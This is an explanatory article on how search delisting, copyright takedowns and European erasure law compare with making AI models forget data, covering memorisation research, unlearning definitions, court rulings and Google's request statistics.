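# What search delisting and takedown systems teach about deciding what AI models forget

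## What it means to delist a page, take down a copy or make a model forget

Delisting a page means removing its link from a search engine's results while the page stays online. In a takedown, an online service removes a copy or a link after someone complains about it. Search engines, video sites and social networks have done both for more than two decades. Much of this work has been for copyright owners. Since a 2014 court ruling, search engines in Europe have also delisted old pages for people who don't want them to appear in searches for their names.

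AI developers now receive requests that sound similar. Someone wants a chatbot to stop giving out a home address, a novelist wants a book removed from a model, or a government wants a model to be unable to help anyone make a nerve agent. A forget request asks an AI developer to stop a model or product from holding or producing something. What the developer can do to fulfill it depends on how the system holds information, and a trained model holds information very differently from a search index or a hosting platform.

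### How an index, a host and a model hold a phone number

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses this sentence as an example of text that a model might learn from, and the example works just as well for search delisting and takedowns.

A search engine uses programs called crawlers to download pages, then analyses them and stores the results in an index. This is usually an inverted index, which maps words to the pages that contain them. In a three-document example from Vilella and Ruffo's *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025), the entry for "banana" records that the word comes second in document one and first in document two. An entry for "Susan" would list the pages containing that name and its position in each. To delist a page, the engine removes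 it from the index or keeps it there but leaves it out of the results for certain searches, such as those for Susan's name. The page itself does not change. People can still reach it by typing its address, through social media or through another search engine, as Google explains in *Contact a website owner*.

A hosting platform stores the file, so deleting it destroys that copy, though others may survive elsewhere. US copyright law treats hosts and search engines separately. Under section 512 of the copyright statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a complaint to a host must identify the material, while a complaint to a search engine must identify the link. Both must include enough information for the company to locate the material or link, so the procedure depends on there being a location to find.

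A trained model mostly does not store Susan's sentence in any one place. A model consists of weights, numbers that determine how it responds. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make better predictions more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which a model completes at random early in training and later completes with "right", "around" or "back". Susan's sentence would likewise slightly change a great many weights that millions of other sentences also change.

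OpenAI adds that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. That is right in that the weights contain no file with Susan's sentence in it, but a model can still memorise text, which means its weights store the text closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so completely that the opening words were enough to produce nearly the whole text.

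*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, based on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. A phone number of ten random digits contains about 33 bits, which is the capacity of nine or ten weights. But the number need not be stored in any small group of weights, and nobody can identify which weights hold it. Bogen and colleagues conclude that there is no way to cleanly find and delete one training example inside a model.

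Europe's legal right to erasure fits trained models badly. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that the right was workable while companies kept data in structured stores such as Google's index, and that lawmakers did not have machine learning in mind. Liu compares training on someone's data to eating their cheesecake, after which the owner would much rather be paid for it than get it back.

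### Four places where an AI product can forget

A developer can act on Susan's number in four parts of an AI product: the training data, the weights, the sources the product looks up while answering, and a filter on its output.

The training data is a collection of files, so the developer can search it and delete from it much as a host can. Deleting Susan's sentence from the data changes only models trained afterwards, not one that has already learned from it. Finding every copy is difficult because training sets are not arranged by person. Someone also has to decide what the request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether a request about photographs of Susan would include family pictures or pictures where she is in the background.

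A developer can also change a model's weights by training it further so that it declines to answer or answers differently. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private information about individuals. Alternatively, the developer can discard the weights and train a new model on cleaned data. Unlearning refers to methods that try to get a similar result without full retraining.

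Many chatbots also look things up. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search the web for an answer, and personal information can enter the response that way. Other products search a fixed collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages along with the user's question (retrieval-augmented generation). If Susan's number came from such a passage, the operator can delete the passage and the product will stop finding it, with no retraining, as Vilella and Ruffo note. Of the four places, this one most resembles a search index. But the model's developer may not control it. In that case, Susan's request should go to whoever added the database to the system, according to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a summary of guidance from the French data protection authority.

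The last method is the output filter, a separate check that blocks or changes an answer before the user sees it. A filter could block any answer that contains 555-123-4567, but it needs the number to do so, and the company ends up with a list of the things people asked it to forget. Facebook met this problem years ago, when it asked people to upload the intimate images they wanted kept off the platform. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the French authority prefers general rules against giving out personal data over blacklists of particular items. A filter also runs on the operator's computers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the model without the filter.

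### Data removal and suppression

These interventions have two aims. Data removal means producing a model that Susan's sentence did not influence. Suppression means making a model or product less likely to output her number, though the weights may still hold it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out data removal exactly. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget, in this case every example that contains Susan's number. Training involves chance (the order of the examples matters, for one thing), so training on D gives a spread of possible models, each with some probability. An unlearning method takes the existing model and F, and returns a new model. Removal is exact if

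distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of models trained on D without F.

Exact equality is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers accept a distance between the two distributions of at most some tolerance τ. They can measure this distance on the models' weights or behaviour, but they always compare against the model that never trained on F. The definition does not require the new model to stop producing information about Susan. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for this aim, though most of the field also uses it for suppression.

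A filter that blocks 555-123-4567 suppresses the number without removing it from the model. The weights are unchanged, and a user who asks for the digits spelled out as words may still get them. Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which a paraphrase or a question in another language recovered material that a model had supposedly forgotten. If a law requires the developer to take Susan's data out of training, the developer cannot comply by adding a filter, however well it works.

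A model trained without a passage can still complete it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

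The gap between 40% and 1% suggests that incomplete deletion caused most of the problem. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had stayed in the data, and some of the remaining passages were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. If Susan's number came back, it would probably be because the data still contained a near-duplicate, such as a copy typed with dots instead of hyphens. A model is very unlikely to produce ten random digits by chance, but it might infer her number if her employer assigns consecutive numbers and her colleagues' numbers are still in the data.

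So neither aim delivers the other. Bogen and colleagues list this as two of five mismatches between what people hope for from unlearning and what its methods do:

1. Suppressing an output does not replace removing the training data.
2. Removing training data does not guarantee that the output stops.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
4. A model is not the same thing as the uses people make of its outputs.
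5. Unlearning can have unintended consequences.

The third mismatch affects how developers check their work. They usually question the model and read its answers, which tests the outputs but not the weights. The answers also depend on what the user types. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer has retrained a model without one person's records. A user then types in that person's address and other public details, and the model infers the person's health from what it learned about similar people. Someone who typed in Susan's office and a colleague's extension might get her number in the same way.

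A model can give the same correct answer about Susan to an old friend of hers or to a stalker, and no change to its weights can enable it to tell the two apart.

Some unintended consequences are obvious. A filter that blocks every phone number also withholds a plumber's, which is over-removal, the removal of material that the rules did not require anyone to remove. Others are harder to foresee. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) gave language models extra training on text that contained real email addresses, each appearing once, and then tried to extract the addresses with thousands of prompts. When they removed some people's addresses and retrained, the models could memorise other people's. The largest model had 8 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, and the size of the effect in a leading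 chatbot is unknown. But a developer that grants Susan's request cannot assume that other people are no worse off.

### People, works and capabilities

Forget requests come in three kinds, and the right aim depends on the kind. Susan's is about a person. If she objects that a company used her data without consent, removal addresses her objection, and what the model can say may hardly matter. If strangers keep ringing her, she needs suppression, which must also cover the web pages the chatbot looks up. OpenAI offers suppression. Anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's responses on the ground that it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate.

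Requests about works concern songs, books, articles, pictures and characters. The owner can usually supply the original, but that doesn't fully define what to remove, because copyright also covers close imitations, and pieces of a famous work appear in many other places. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. It can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photographs that included him.

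When a request is to remove a capability, there is often no original document to hand over. A few documents are dangerous in themselves, and Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But most dangerous knowledge is put together from harmless parts. A high school chemistry course, for instance, is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. In such cases nobody can write down F, in the notation above. Yoon and colleagues think there is a deeper difficulty, because a developer must first decide whether the model should refuse only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. In practice, suppression is the only option left for most capability requests.

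Liu suggests that developers can be more lenient about this kind of correction than about private or copyrighted data, because no law requires it and people already accept models that are "sufficiently safe". That seems doubtful for the worst cases, since one working recipe for a weapon could do more harm than many leaked phone numbers.

### What any removal system has to settle

Before removing anything, a company must decide whose requests count and what happens when it gets one wrong. Eight questions cover most of these decisions, and section 512 is one set of answers for companies that host other people's material.

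| Question | Answer for hosts under section 512 |
|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The copyright owner, or someone with authority to act for the owner |
| On what ground? | A good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use |
| Who decides? | The host, without a court; a host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection from damages |
| What exactly does the company remove? | The material that the notice identifies and locates |
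| Who is told? | The user who posted it |
| Who can appeal? | That user, by counter-notice, a formal reply asking for the material back; the host restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court first |
| What does the company publish? | Nothing about individual notices or their number |
| What does a false request cost? | Damages and legal fees, if the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts |

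Several of these answers depend on there being an uploader. A person whose video disappears usually notices and has a reason to object. The put-back procedure covers only material that a host stores for a subscriber, so section 512 gives no such right to a website that loses its link in a search engine. The gap is wider with a model, because nobody uploaded Susan's number to the chatbot, and an overly broad filter harms users who never learn what the answer would have been. What the company publishes therefore matters more, for instance a transparency report, which is a regular account of how many requests it received and what it did with them.

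Removal was also easier to check in the older systems. Susan can search for her name and see that the link is gone, but if she asks a chatbot for her number in a hundred ways and gets nothing, she still doesn't know whether the weights hold it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers' tests cannot ensure that forgotten data is unrecoverable either. Inspecting the weights may not settle the question. Liu explains that two different sets of training data can produce the same model, so a developer that retrained without Susan's sentence might be unable to prove it from the weights alone.

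## Delisting names from Google Search in Europe

In early 1998 the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. The Spanish labour ministry had ordered the notices to attract bidders. In 2010, years after the matter had closed, a Google search for Costeja's name still led to them. He complained to Spain's data protection authority about both the newspaper and Google. The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully, and upheld the one against Google. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

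The Court ruled in May 2014 that a search engine is itself responsible for the personal data it collects and ranks. A person can therefore ask Google to drop a link to a page that is true, lawful and still online. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, its running account of these requests, quotes the Court's test. Google must consider the public's interest in the link and the person's role in public life, and delist the link if it is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive".

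The Court worried that a search for someone's name gathers scattered facts into a profile that few people could otherwise assemble, so the right covers only searches for that name. Someone who searches for 1998 property auctions in Barcelona can still reach the two notices through Google.

The ruling also left the first decision on every request to the search engine. Google opened a web form at the end of May 2014 and had received more than 100,000 requests by early August. It set up an advisory council of academics, media people, regulators and others to help it set criteria for difficult requests.

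### Grounds, exceptions and who has to prove what

Since 2018 the right has rested on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, including search engines, schools, shops and (with much more difficulty) AI developers. Europe's national data protection authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists the six grounds on which a person can ask for erasure:

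1. The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
2. The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
3. The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
4. The organisation used the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires the organisation to erase the data.
6. An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

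The organisation can still refuse if it needs the data for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims.

For search engines, the main conflict is between a person's objection and the public's freedom of information. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a short checklist for search companies, explains that once someone objects on the basis of their particular situation, the company has to delist the link unless it can show compelling grounds for keeping it. In one of the checklist's examples, an adult is embarrassed by a forum post from when they were 14, and the search engine should delist it unless an exception applies. A search engine may refuse a senior official who wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in their own office.

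A person who says that a page is false has more to prove. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticised their business and, they said, contained false claims. The Court of Justice held that the person must show that the information, or at least a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only produce evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to win a case against the publisher first. Google must delist if the evidence is good enough, but otherwise it may keep the link until a court decides, and it has no duty to investigate the facts itself. Once Google learns of ongoing proceedings about the accuracy of a page, it must add a warning to the search result.

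This division of labour seems sensible because the person knows whether they went bankrupt, while a reviewer at Google has little more than a web page to go on. It also gives publishers some protection, since otherwise anyone could get an accurate article delisted by calling it false.

Sensitive information, such as someone's religion, health or sex life, gets extra protection. *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) concerned four people whom the CNIL, France's data protection authority, had refused to help. The Court held that when a page reveals such information, a search engine that receives a delisting request may keep the link only if this is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. A person who has plainly made the information public themselves has a weaker claim.

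One of the four had been under investigation over the funding of a political party. Most of the articles in the results dated from the start of the investigation and did not mention that a judge had later dismissed the case against him. The Court held that even if Google keeps such articles in its results, it must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with pages about the outcome at the top.

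### From the web form to the courts

*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), whose authors all worked at Google, gives the fullest account of how the company handles a request. According to the paper, people in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland can use the web form. They provide a document that verifies their identity, which need not be a government ID. They then list the exact web addresses (URLs) they want delisted and the searches that lead to those pages, and briefly explain how each page relates to them.

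At least one human reviewer examines every request. The reviewer first checks that the request is usable and that the person has a connection to Europe. They then consider who is asking (a child, a politician, a private person), what the page contains and who published it. A government register carries more weight than an anonymous blog, because a government may have published the record so that people could find it. The reviewer can ask for more information and decides on each URL separately.

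Google emails the person its decision, with a brief explanation if it refuses. The GDPR allows one month for a reply, or three in complicated cases. Google took a median of 85 days to decide requests made in the first two months after the ruling, partly because reviewers were still working out what "irrelevant" or "excessive" meant in practice. From 2017 onward, the median was six days.

In October 2026 a court in Milan ordered Google to change its procedure for handling delisting requests. Members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, brought the case. Google must let people attach supporting documents to their requests, and when it refuses a request, it must give understandable reasons specific to the case (D'Enrico, 2026, *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura*). The court set a deadline of 15 November and a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay. It found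 Google's replies too standardised and automated, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Google said it would appeal and called its review rigorous and fair, according to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026).

Bertram and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no part of the decision was automated. That does not necessarily contradict the Milan court, because a person can make a careful decision and then send a stock reply. But the requester sees only the stock reply, which gives them little idea of what to argue next, or whether to argue at all. The right to attach documents also matters, because since the 2022 ruling people have had to prove that a page is wrong, which is hard to do in a short comment.

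Someone who disagrees with Google's decision can sue or complain to their national data protection authority, which can order the company to delist. Google can challenge such an order in court, as it did in Costeja's case.

### Three decisions

Google publishes short, anonymous summaries of some requests. In one, the Austrian data protection authority asked Google to delist 12 URLs on behalf of someone who had faced legal proceedings over a fraternity's invitation flyer containing banned nationalist lyrics. The authorities later dropped the case. Google delisted all 12 URLs because the person had been a student at the time and had no involvement in politics. The subject was political and the pages reported a real event, so the student's obscurity seems to have been the deciding factor. If the student later ran for parliament, the case for delisting would probably be weaker, but Google might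 not find out.

A Bulgarian politician asked Google to delist 11 news articles and blog posts from 2012. They reported allegedly illegal conduct in the politician's profession, and some mentioned the politician's sexual orientation. Google refused to delist any of them because the politician still held a public role. Sexual orientation is among the facts that the 2019 ruling protects most strongly, but the politician had already discussed it in a book.

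Bertram and colleagues describe a businessman convicted of benefit fraud who sent Google papers that appeared to show a court had acquitted him. Reviewers delisted 150 URLs. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers rechecked his papers, found that they were forged, and restored all 150 URLs. Google discovered the mistake only because he made a second request. The process gave publishers and readers no chance to point out that the acquittal never happened.

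### Delisting stops at Europe's borders

In 2015 the CNIL told Google to delist links worldwide. Google had been removing them only from its European sites, such as google.fr, so a user in Paris could switch to google.com and find the missing result. Google refused, and the CNIL fined it €100,000 in 2016. That year Google also began hiding delisted links on every version of its site, including google.com, from users who appeared to be in the requester's country.

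The Court of Justice settled most of the dispute in *Google v CNIL* (2019). It held that EU law requires a search engine to delist a link on its versions for all member states, and to take measures that prevent or seriously discourage users there from reaching the link through other versions. EU law does not require worldwide delisting, because many countries either have no right to delisting or balance privacy and access to information differently, but the Court left national authorities free to order it in a particular case.

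The limit probably makes little difference to most people. Bertram and colleagues found that, for country-code domains such as .fr or .it, at least three-quarters of the URLs came from requesters in the matching country. Someone in Lyon with a minor conviction there mostly worries about local landlords and employers. But delisting with this limit gives much less protection to someone who has emigrated to Canada or whose family lives in Morocco.

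Directories of addresses are another gap, because many have their own search boxes, which a delisting from Google does not affect.

### What people ask for and what Google delists

By 16 February 2025 Google had received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 URLs. It had delisted 3,028,798 of these URLs, or 51.3% of those it had decided on, and refused to delist 2,876,931. The remaining 900,000 or so were waiting for review or more information. Annual requests rose from about 124,000 in 2018 to 177,000 in 2024. The newest figures are for individual countries. Poles made nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 in 2024, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), and Google approved about half.

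The share of URLs that Google delists has also risen. It was 43.4% in February 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported, and 44.5% in May 2019. These shares change slowly because they cover all decisions to date. Subtracting the 2019 counts from the 2025 counts suggests that Google delisted nearly 60% of the URLs it decided on between those years, though the two sets of counts do not match exactly.

Google may have become more willing to delist pages, but people may also be asking it to delist different kinds of pages. The site with the most delisted links is now mrkoll.se, a Swedish directory of people, where Google has delisted about three-quarters of the URLs requested. No Swedish people directory was among the twenty most requested sites in the 2019 study.

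That study covered 3.2 million URLs from about 500,000 requesters over five years. From January 2016 reviewers also labelled each URL by the kind of site, the kind of requester and what the page contained. The labels show how much the result depends on the content of the page:

| What the page contained | Share of requested URLs | Delisted |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the requester's name in the text | 20.0% | 100.0% |
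| Personal information, such as a home address | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Sensitive personal information, such as health | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 16.3% | 70.4% |
| Crime | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Something the requester wrote | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Politics | 3.5% | 3.4% |

So the overall rate is a poor guide to how Google handles hard cases. More than a third of the delistings in this table were of pages whose text didn't mention the person, so the public lost nothing. Cases about home addresses were almost as easy to decide. Google had to balance privacy against the public interest mainly in cases about crime, where it delisted about half, and professional wrongdoing, where it delisted a fifth.

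The table leaves out requests that failed because of the requester's mistakes, such as entering "facebook.com" instead of the address of a particular profile. About a quarter of requests failed this way. Excluding them, Google delisted about 55% of URLs.

Google also delisted URLs at different rates depending on who asked: 77.2% for children, 46.5% for private individuals, 13.2% for politicians and officials, and 0% for companies, which have no right to delisting.

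The top thousand requesters, 0.2% of the total, accounted for 16.3% of the URLs requested and 23.4% of those delisted. Most were law firms and reputation management agencies. The busiest requested the delisting of 8,222 URLs, while three-quarters of all requesters asked for five or fewer. These figures imply that Google delisted roughly 64% of the URLs the top thousand requested and 41% of those everyone else did. The professionals may choose stronger cases, or they may fill in the form correctly.

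The pages people ask Google to delist vary with local journalism. News made up 33% of the URLs requested from Italy and 26% from the UK, but only 12% from France and 11% from Germany. Bertram and colleagues point out that French and German newspapers tend to leave people's names out of crime stories, so there is less to delist later. Requests about directories fell steeply after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. When the researchers checked 500 of the most requested directories that had received no further requests, only 54.6% were still online, so action at the source had apparently done more than link-by-link delisting could.

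Outsiders cannot check whether Google decided well, because the study, to protect the people involved, names no delisted page and gives no sample of reviewers' decisions. Google has had to correct even its simple counts. Its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* records that the company stopped counting automated spam requests in 2017 and in 2019 corrected an error that had inflated the total by 65,063 URLs. Google's main page also attributes a fifth of all requested URLs, 1.4 million, to 1% of requesters "as of January 2018". By then, people had asked about only 2.3 million URLs in total, so the label must be out of date.

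### The publisher's weak position

A newspaper has no formal part in this process. The requester can appeal a refusal to a regulator, but the newspaper has no equivalent way to appeal a delisting. In the 2022 case, the Court held that Google does not have to arrange an exchange of arguments with the publisher before deciding.

For several years Google notified publishers after delisting their pages. In July 2014 it told the BBC that it had delisted a blog post by the journalist Robert Peston about Stan O'Neal, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch. Peston complained publicly, assuming that O'Neal had made the request, but it had come from someone who had commented on the post. The post still appeared in searches for O'Neal's name. The *Guardian* received notices about six of its articles that week, protested, and had several links restored within days.

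The notices helped publishers catch errors, but they also showed publishers which stories someone wanted people to forget. In 2015 the BBC began regularly publishing a list of its delisted pages because it believed the public should know what was missing. Newspapers also wrote new articles about delistings, some of which repeated the old details. In one case, Google had removed links about a person's minor offence from almost ten years earlier, but searches for the person's name then returned new articles that described the offence again. In August 2015 the UK's data protection regulator ordered Google to delist nine links to those articles.

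Lists like the BBC's also made research possible. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), Xue, Magno and colleagues studied 283 articles that British media had disclosed as delisted. Bertram and colleagues note that 221 of them concerned sexual assault, murder, terrorism and other crimes. Such subjects were much less common in delisting requests as a whole.

Xue and colleagues then worked out who had probably requested the delistings. A delisted article disappears only from searches for one name, so an investigator can search for each person in the article and see which name no longer brings it up. The team identified 80 requesters this way. An investigator can also find delisted links without a published list of them. The team ran similar searches on the names in a newspaper's archived articles and found two delisted links that no one had disclosed. This kind of comparison can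 be used on any system that hides something for one query and shows it for others.

In March 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for failing to delist two results properly and partly for telling site owners about delistings. A site owner who knows which link was delisted can move the page to a new address, where Google will index it again. The authority also thought that the warning about these notices on Google's form might discourage people from requesting delisting. A Stockholm court later reduced the fine to 52 million kronor. In early 2024 Google stopped notifying publishers. According to the EDPB's 2026 checklist, search engines generally have no need to inform the source website.

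The regulators are right that notifying a publisher can defeat the purpose of a delisting. But without a notice, the publisher has to discover the delisting for itself, and a forged acquittal can go unnoticed. Contacting the publisher only before a difficult decision would be a reasonable compromise, and the European regulators' first guidelines, in 2014, allowed for it. Some requesters would still be exposed to hostile editors, but only in cases where Google needs information from the publisher.

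Publishers can remove more from search than Google would, by listing pages in a file that tells search engines not to crawl them. Bertram and colleagues looked at the URLs that people had asked Google to delist from one popular Italian news site, and found about 20% of them in the site's file. These included some that Google had refused to delist in the public interest. Those articles disappeared from search everywhere and for every query, without anyone having to weigh privacy against the public interest.

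### Erasure requests at ordinary organisations

Google has specialist reviewers and more than a decade of cases to learn from. Most organisations that must obey Article 17 have neither. During 2025, 32 data protection authorities sent a questionnaire about erasure to 7,943 organisations, ranging from ministries and schools to shops and online casinos, and received 764 answers. Most of these organisations had not received a single erasure request in the previous two years. In the resulting report the EDPB describes seven recurring failings:

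1. Organisations had no written procedure for requests, or did not keep it up to date.
2. Staff had little or no training.
3. People received too little information about the right and how to use it.
4. Organisations misunderstood the exceptions or applied them automatically.
5. They did not know how long they should keep data.
6. They had no proper method for deleting data from backups.
7. They tried to anonymise data instead of deleting it, and often did so badly.

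Some organisations made basic mistakes. One believed that the right did not cover personal data in emails. Others let people delete an account or app but kept the associated data. Some online newspapers refused requests by citing freedom of expression, but had no record of weighing it against the person's privacy. Even organisations willing to delete data had trouble with backups, because some systems can only keep or delete a backup as a whole. Model weights pose a more severe version of this problem.

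Almost two-thirds of the authorities still rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it "high". The authorities that carried out formal investigations mostly found that refusals were justified. Actual compliance may be worse, since fewer than one in ten of the organisations replied, and some of the others may not have replied because they had no procedure to describe or feared an investigation.

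Larger organisations and those that received more requests tended to do better, which suggests that practice matters as much as goodwill. A small AI company that receives its first forget request will probably be in the same position as the smaller, less practised organisations, whatever the largest developers build.

Fines for ignoring the right can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the report's examples are far smaller. The Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for dealing with them. Several authorities said they often act in response to individual complaints, so an organisation that never tells people about the right is less likely to face a request, a complaint or a fine.

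## Copyright notices to Google Search

On an average day in 2025, copyright owners reported more than 14 million URLs to Google Search, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. That is about twice as many as people had asked Google to delist under European privacy law in more than ten years. A successful copyright notice removes a link from all searches, while a successful privacy request removes it only from searches for one name. The US Congress created the copyright procedure in 1998, when people still wrote and read such complaints one at a time.

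### The liability shield

In the 1990s copyright owners wanted internet companies to be liable for their users' copying, as a publisher is liable for what it prints. The companies replied that a magazine editor can read every page before printing, but nobody can read millions of posts. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) was the compromise. A company that meets its conditions owes no damages when users infringe copyright through its service. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour, and some people now propose one for AI developers.

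The law covers four kinds of service: networks that carry data, caches that store it briefly, hosts, and search engines. All but the first must respond to takedown notices to keep their protection, though none has to look for infringement itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that responding is voluntary, so a company can ignore a notice and defend itself if the owner sues, but few want to take that risk. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and senders of notices for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They found that companies generally removed the material when they were unsure about a notice.

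A valid notice contains six things:

1. The signature of the copyright owner or an authorised agent.
2. The name or description of the copyrighted work.
3. The material or link to remove, with enough information to find it.
4. The sender's contact details.
5. A statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use.
6. A statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

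The threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the copyright owner. An agent who works for a film studio does not commit perjury by listing the wrong page.

A user who wants the material back has to swear to more than the complainant does. The user must send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake. They must also give their name, address and telephone number and agree that a US federal court can hear the case. The host passes all this to the complainant, so anonymous critics have to reveal their names and addresses to the person they criticised. The host then waits before restoring the material, so even a user who follows the procedure correctly loses two weeks, which may be most of the useful life of a video about an election or a football match. The companies that Urban and colleagues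 interviewed generally called the procedure impractical and said that people seldom used it.

Websites that lose a search link get even less protection. Under the statute, as printed by govinfo, a company that removes something in good faith is not liable to anyone for doing so, even if the material turns out to be lawful. A host keeps this immunity against its own subscribers only if it tells them about the removal and follows the counter-notice procedure. A search engine has no subscribers in this sense, so it gets the immunity without those duties.

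Google accepts counter-notices about search links and says it may then reinstate the link. It notifies site owners who have registered with its Search Console, a free service for people who run websites, but says it often doesn't know who the other owners are or how to reach them. A small shop owner who hasn't registered may notice only that fewer customers are coming.

The penalty for knowingly false notices is hard to collect. A sender who was merely careless can avoid it. The service must also have relied on the claim and removed something, so the sender owes nothing for a false notice that Google rejects. The victim must then show a loss, find the sender (who may be abroad and using a false name) and pay for a lawsuit that could easily cost more than the victim lost from the missing link.

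In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. Fair use is the American rule that permits some unauthorised copying, for instance for criticism or teaching. Google warns on its form that one company paid more than $100,000 in costs and legal fees after targeting material that fair use protected. But such cases are unusual enough that Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) describes the penalty as having "no real teeth". Urban and colleagues recommend making damages easier to win and requiring senders to state the claim of infringement under penalty of perjury. The second change seems particularly reasonable because users who file counter-notices already face a similar threat.

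### From letters to automated lists

In 2008 Google received about one copyright request every six days, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google DMCA Removal Requests Hit High of 7.8M per Week*. By August 2014 it was receiving requests to remove 7.8 million URLs a week. The numbers fell from about 2017, partly because Google had begun to rank pirate sites lower. They rose again when book publishers started to pursue shadow libraries, sites that offer books without permission. The 2025 total passed five billion.

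A publisher or film studio typically hires an enforcement company to file these complaints. The company uses software to search for titles and web addresses that seem to match the client's works, then submits the results in bulk. One notice may list thousands of links. Google's software then checks the list, for example to see which URLs are in its index. Google says that it also uses human reviewers, but it receives nearly 10,000 URLs a minute, so they can look at only a tiny fraction. The average copyright request takes about six hours, while a European delisting request, which a person reads, took a median of six days.

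Google and the companies that send it notices each automated more in response to the other. Urban and colleagues describe how Google introduced web forms, bulk submission and a programme for trusted senders, which made notices easier to send. Enforcement companies sent more of them, so Google had to automate more of its processing. Senders had other reasons to choose Google. Google counts valid notices against a site when ranking search results, so a notice about one page can make the whole site harder to find. It also publishes the number of links each sender reports, which may help an enforcement company win clients.

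When courts block pirate sites or Google drops their links, the sites move to new addresses, which the enforcement companies then report. TorrentFreak's *Google's Piracy Purge* describes the record volume as partly a byproduct of these measures.

TorrentFreak's figures for 2025 show what Google did with the URLs:

| Outcome | Share of reported URLs | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 54% | Google dropped the link from its results |
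| Not in index | 35% | Google had no such page in its results and blocked the URL in advance |
| Duplicate | 8% | Someone had already reported the URL |
| No action | 3% | Google found a problem with the request |

The second row covers more than 1.7 billion links that no one could have found through Google at the time. Google accepts notices about such URLs because it might index the pages later. Enforcement software can therefore report addresses that a pirate site has just created, or even ones it seems likely to create. This carries little risk of harm when the address belongs to another copy of a known shadow library. But if the software guesses wrongly, an innocent page might never appear in Google, and its owner would not see a drop in traffic that might prompt them to investigate.

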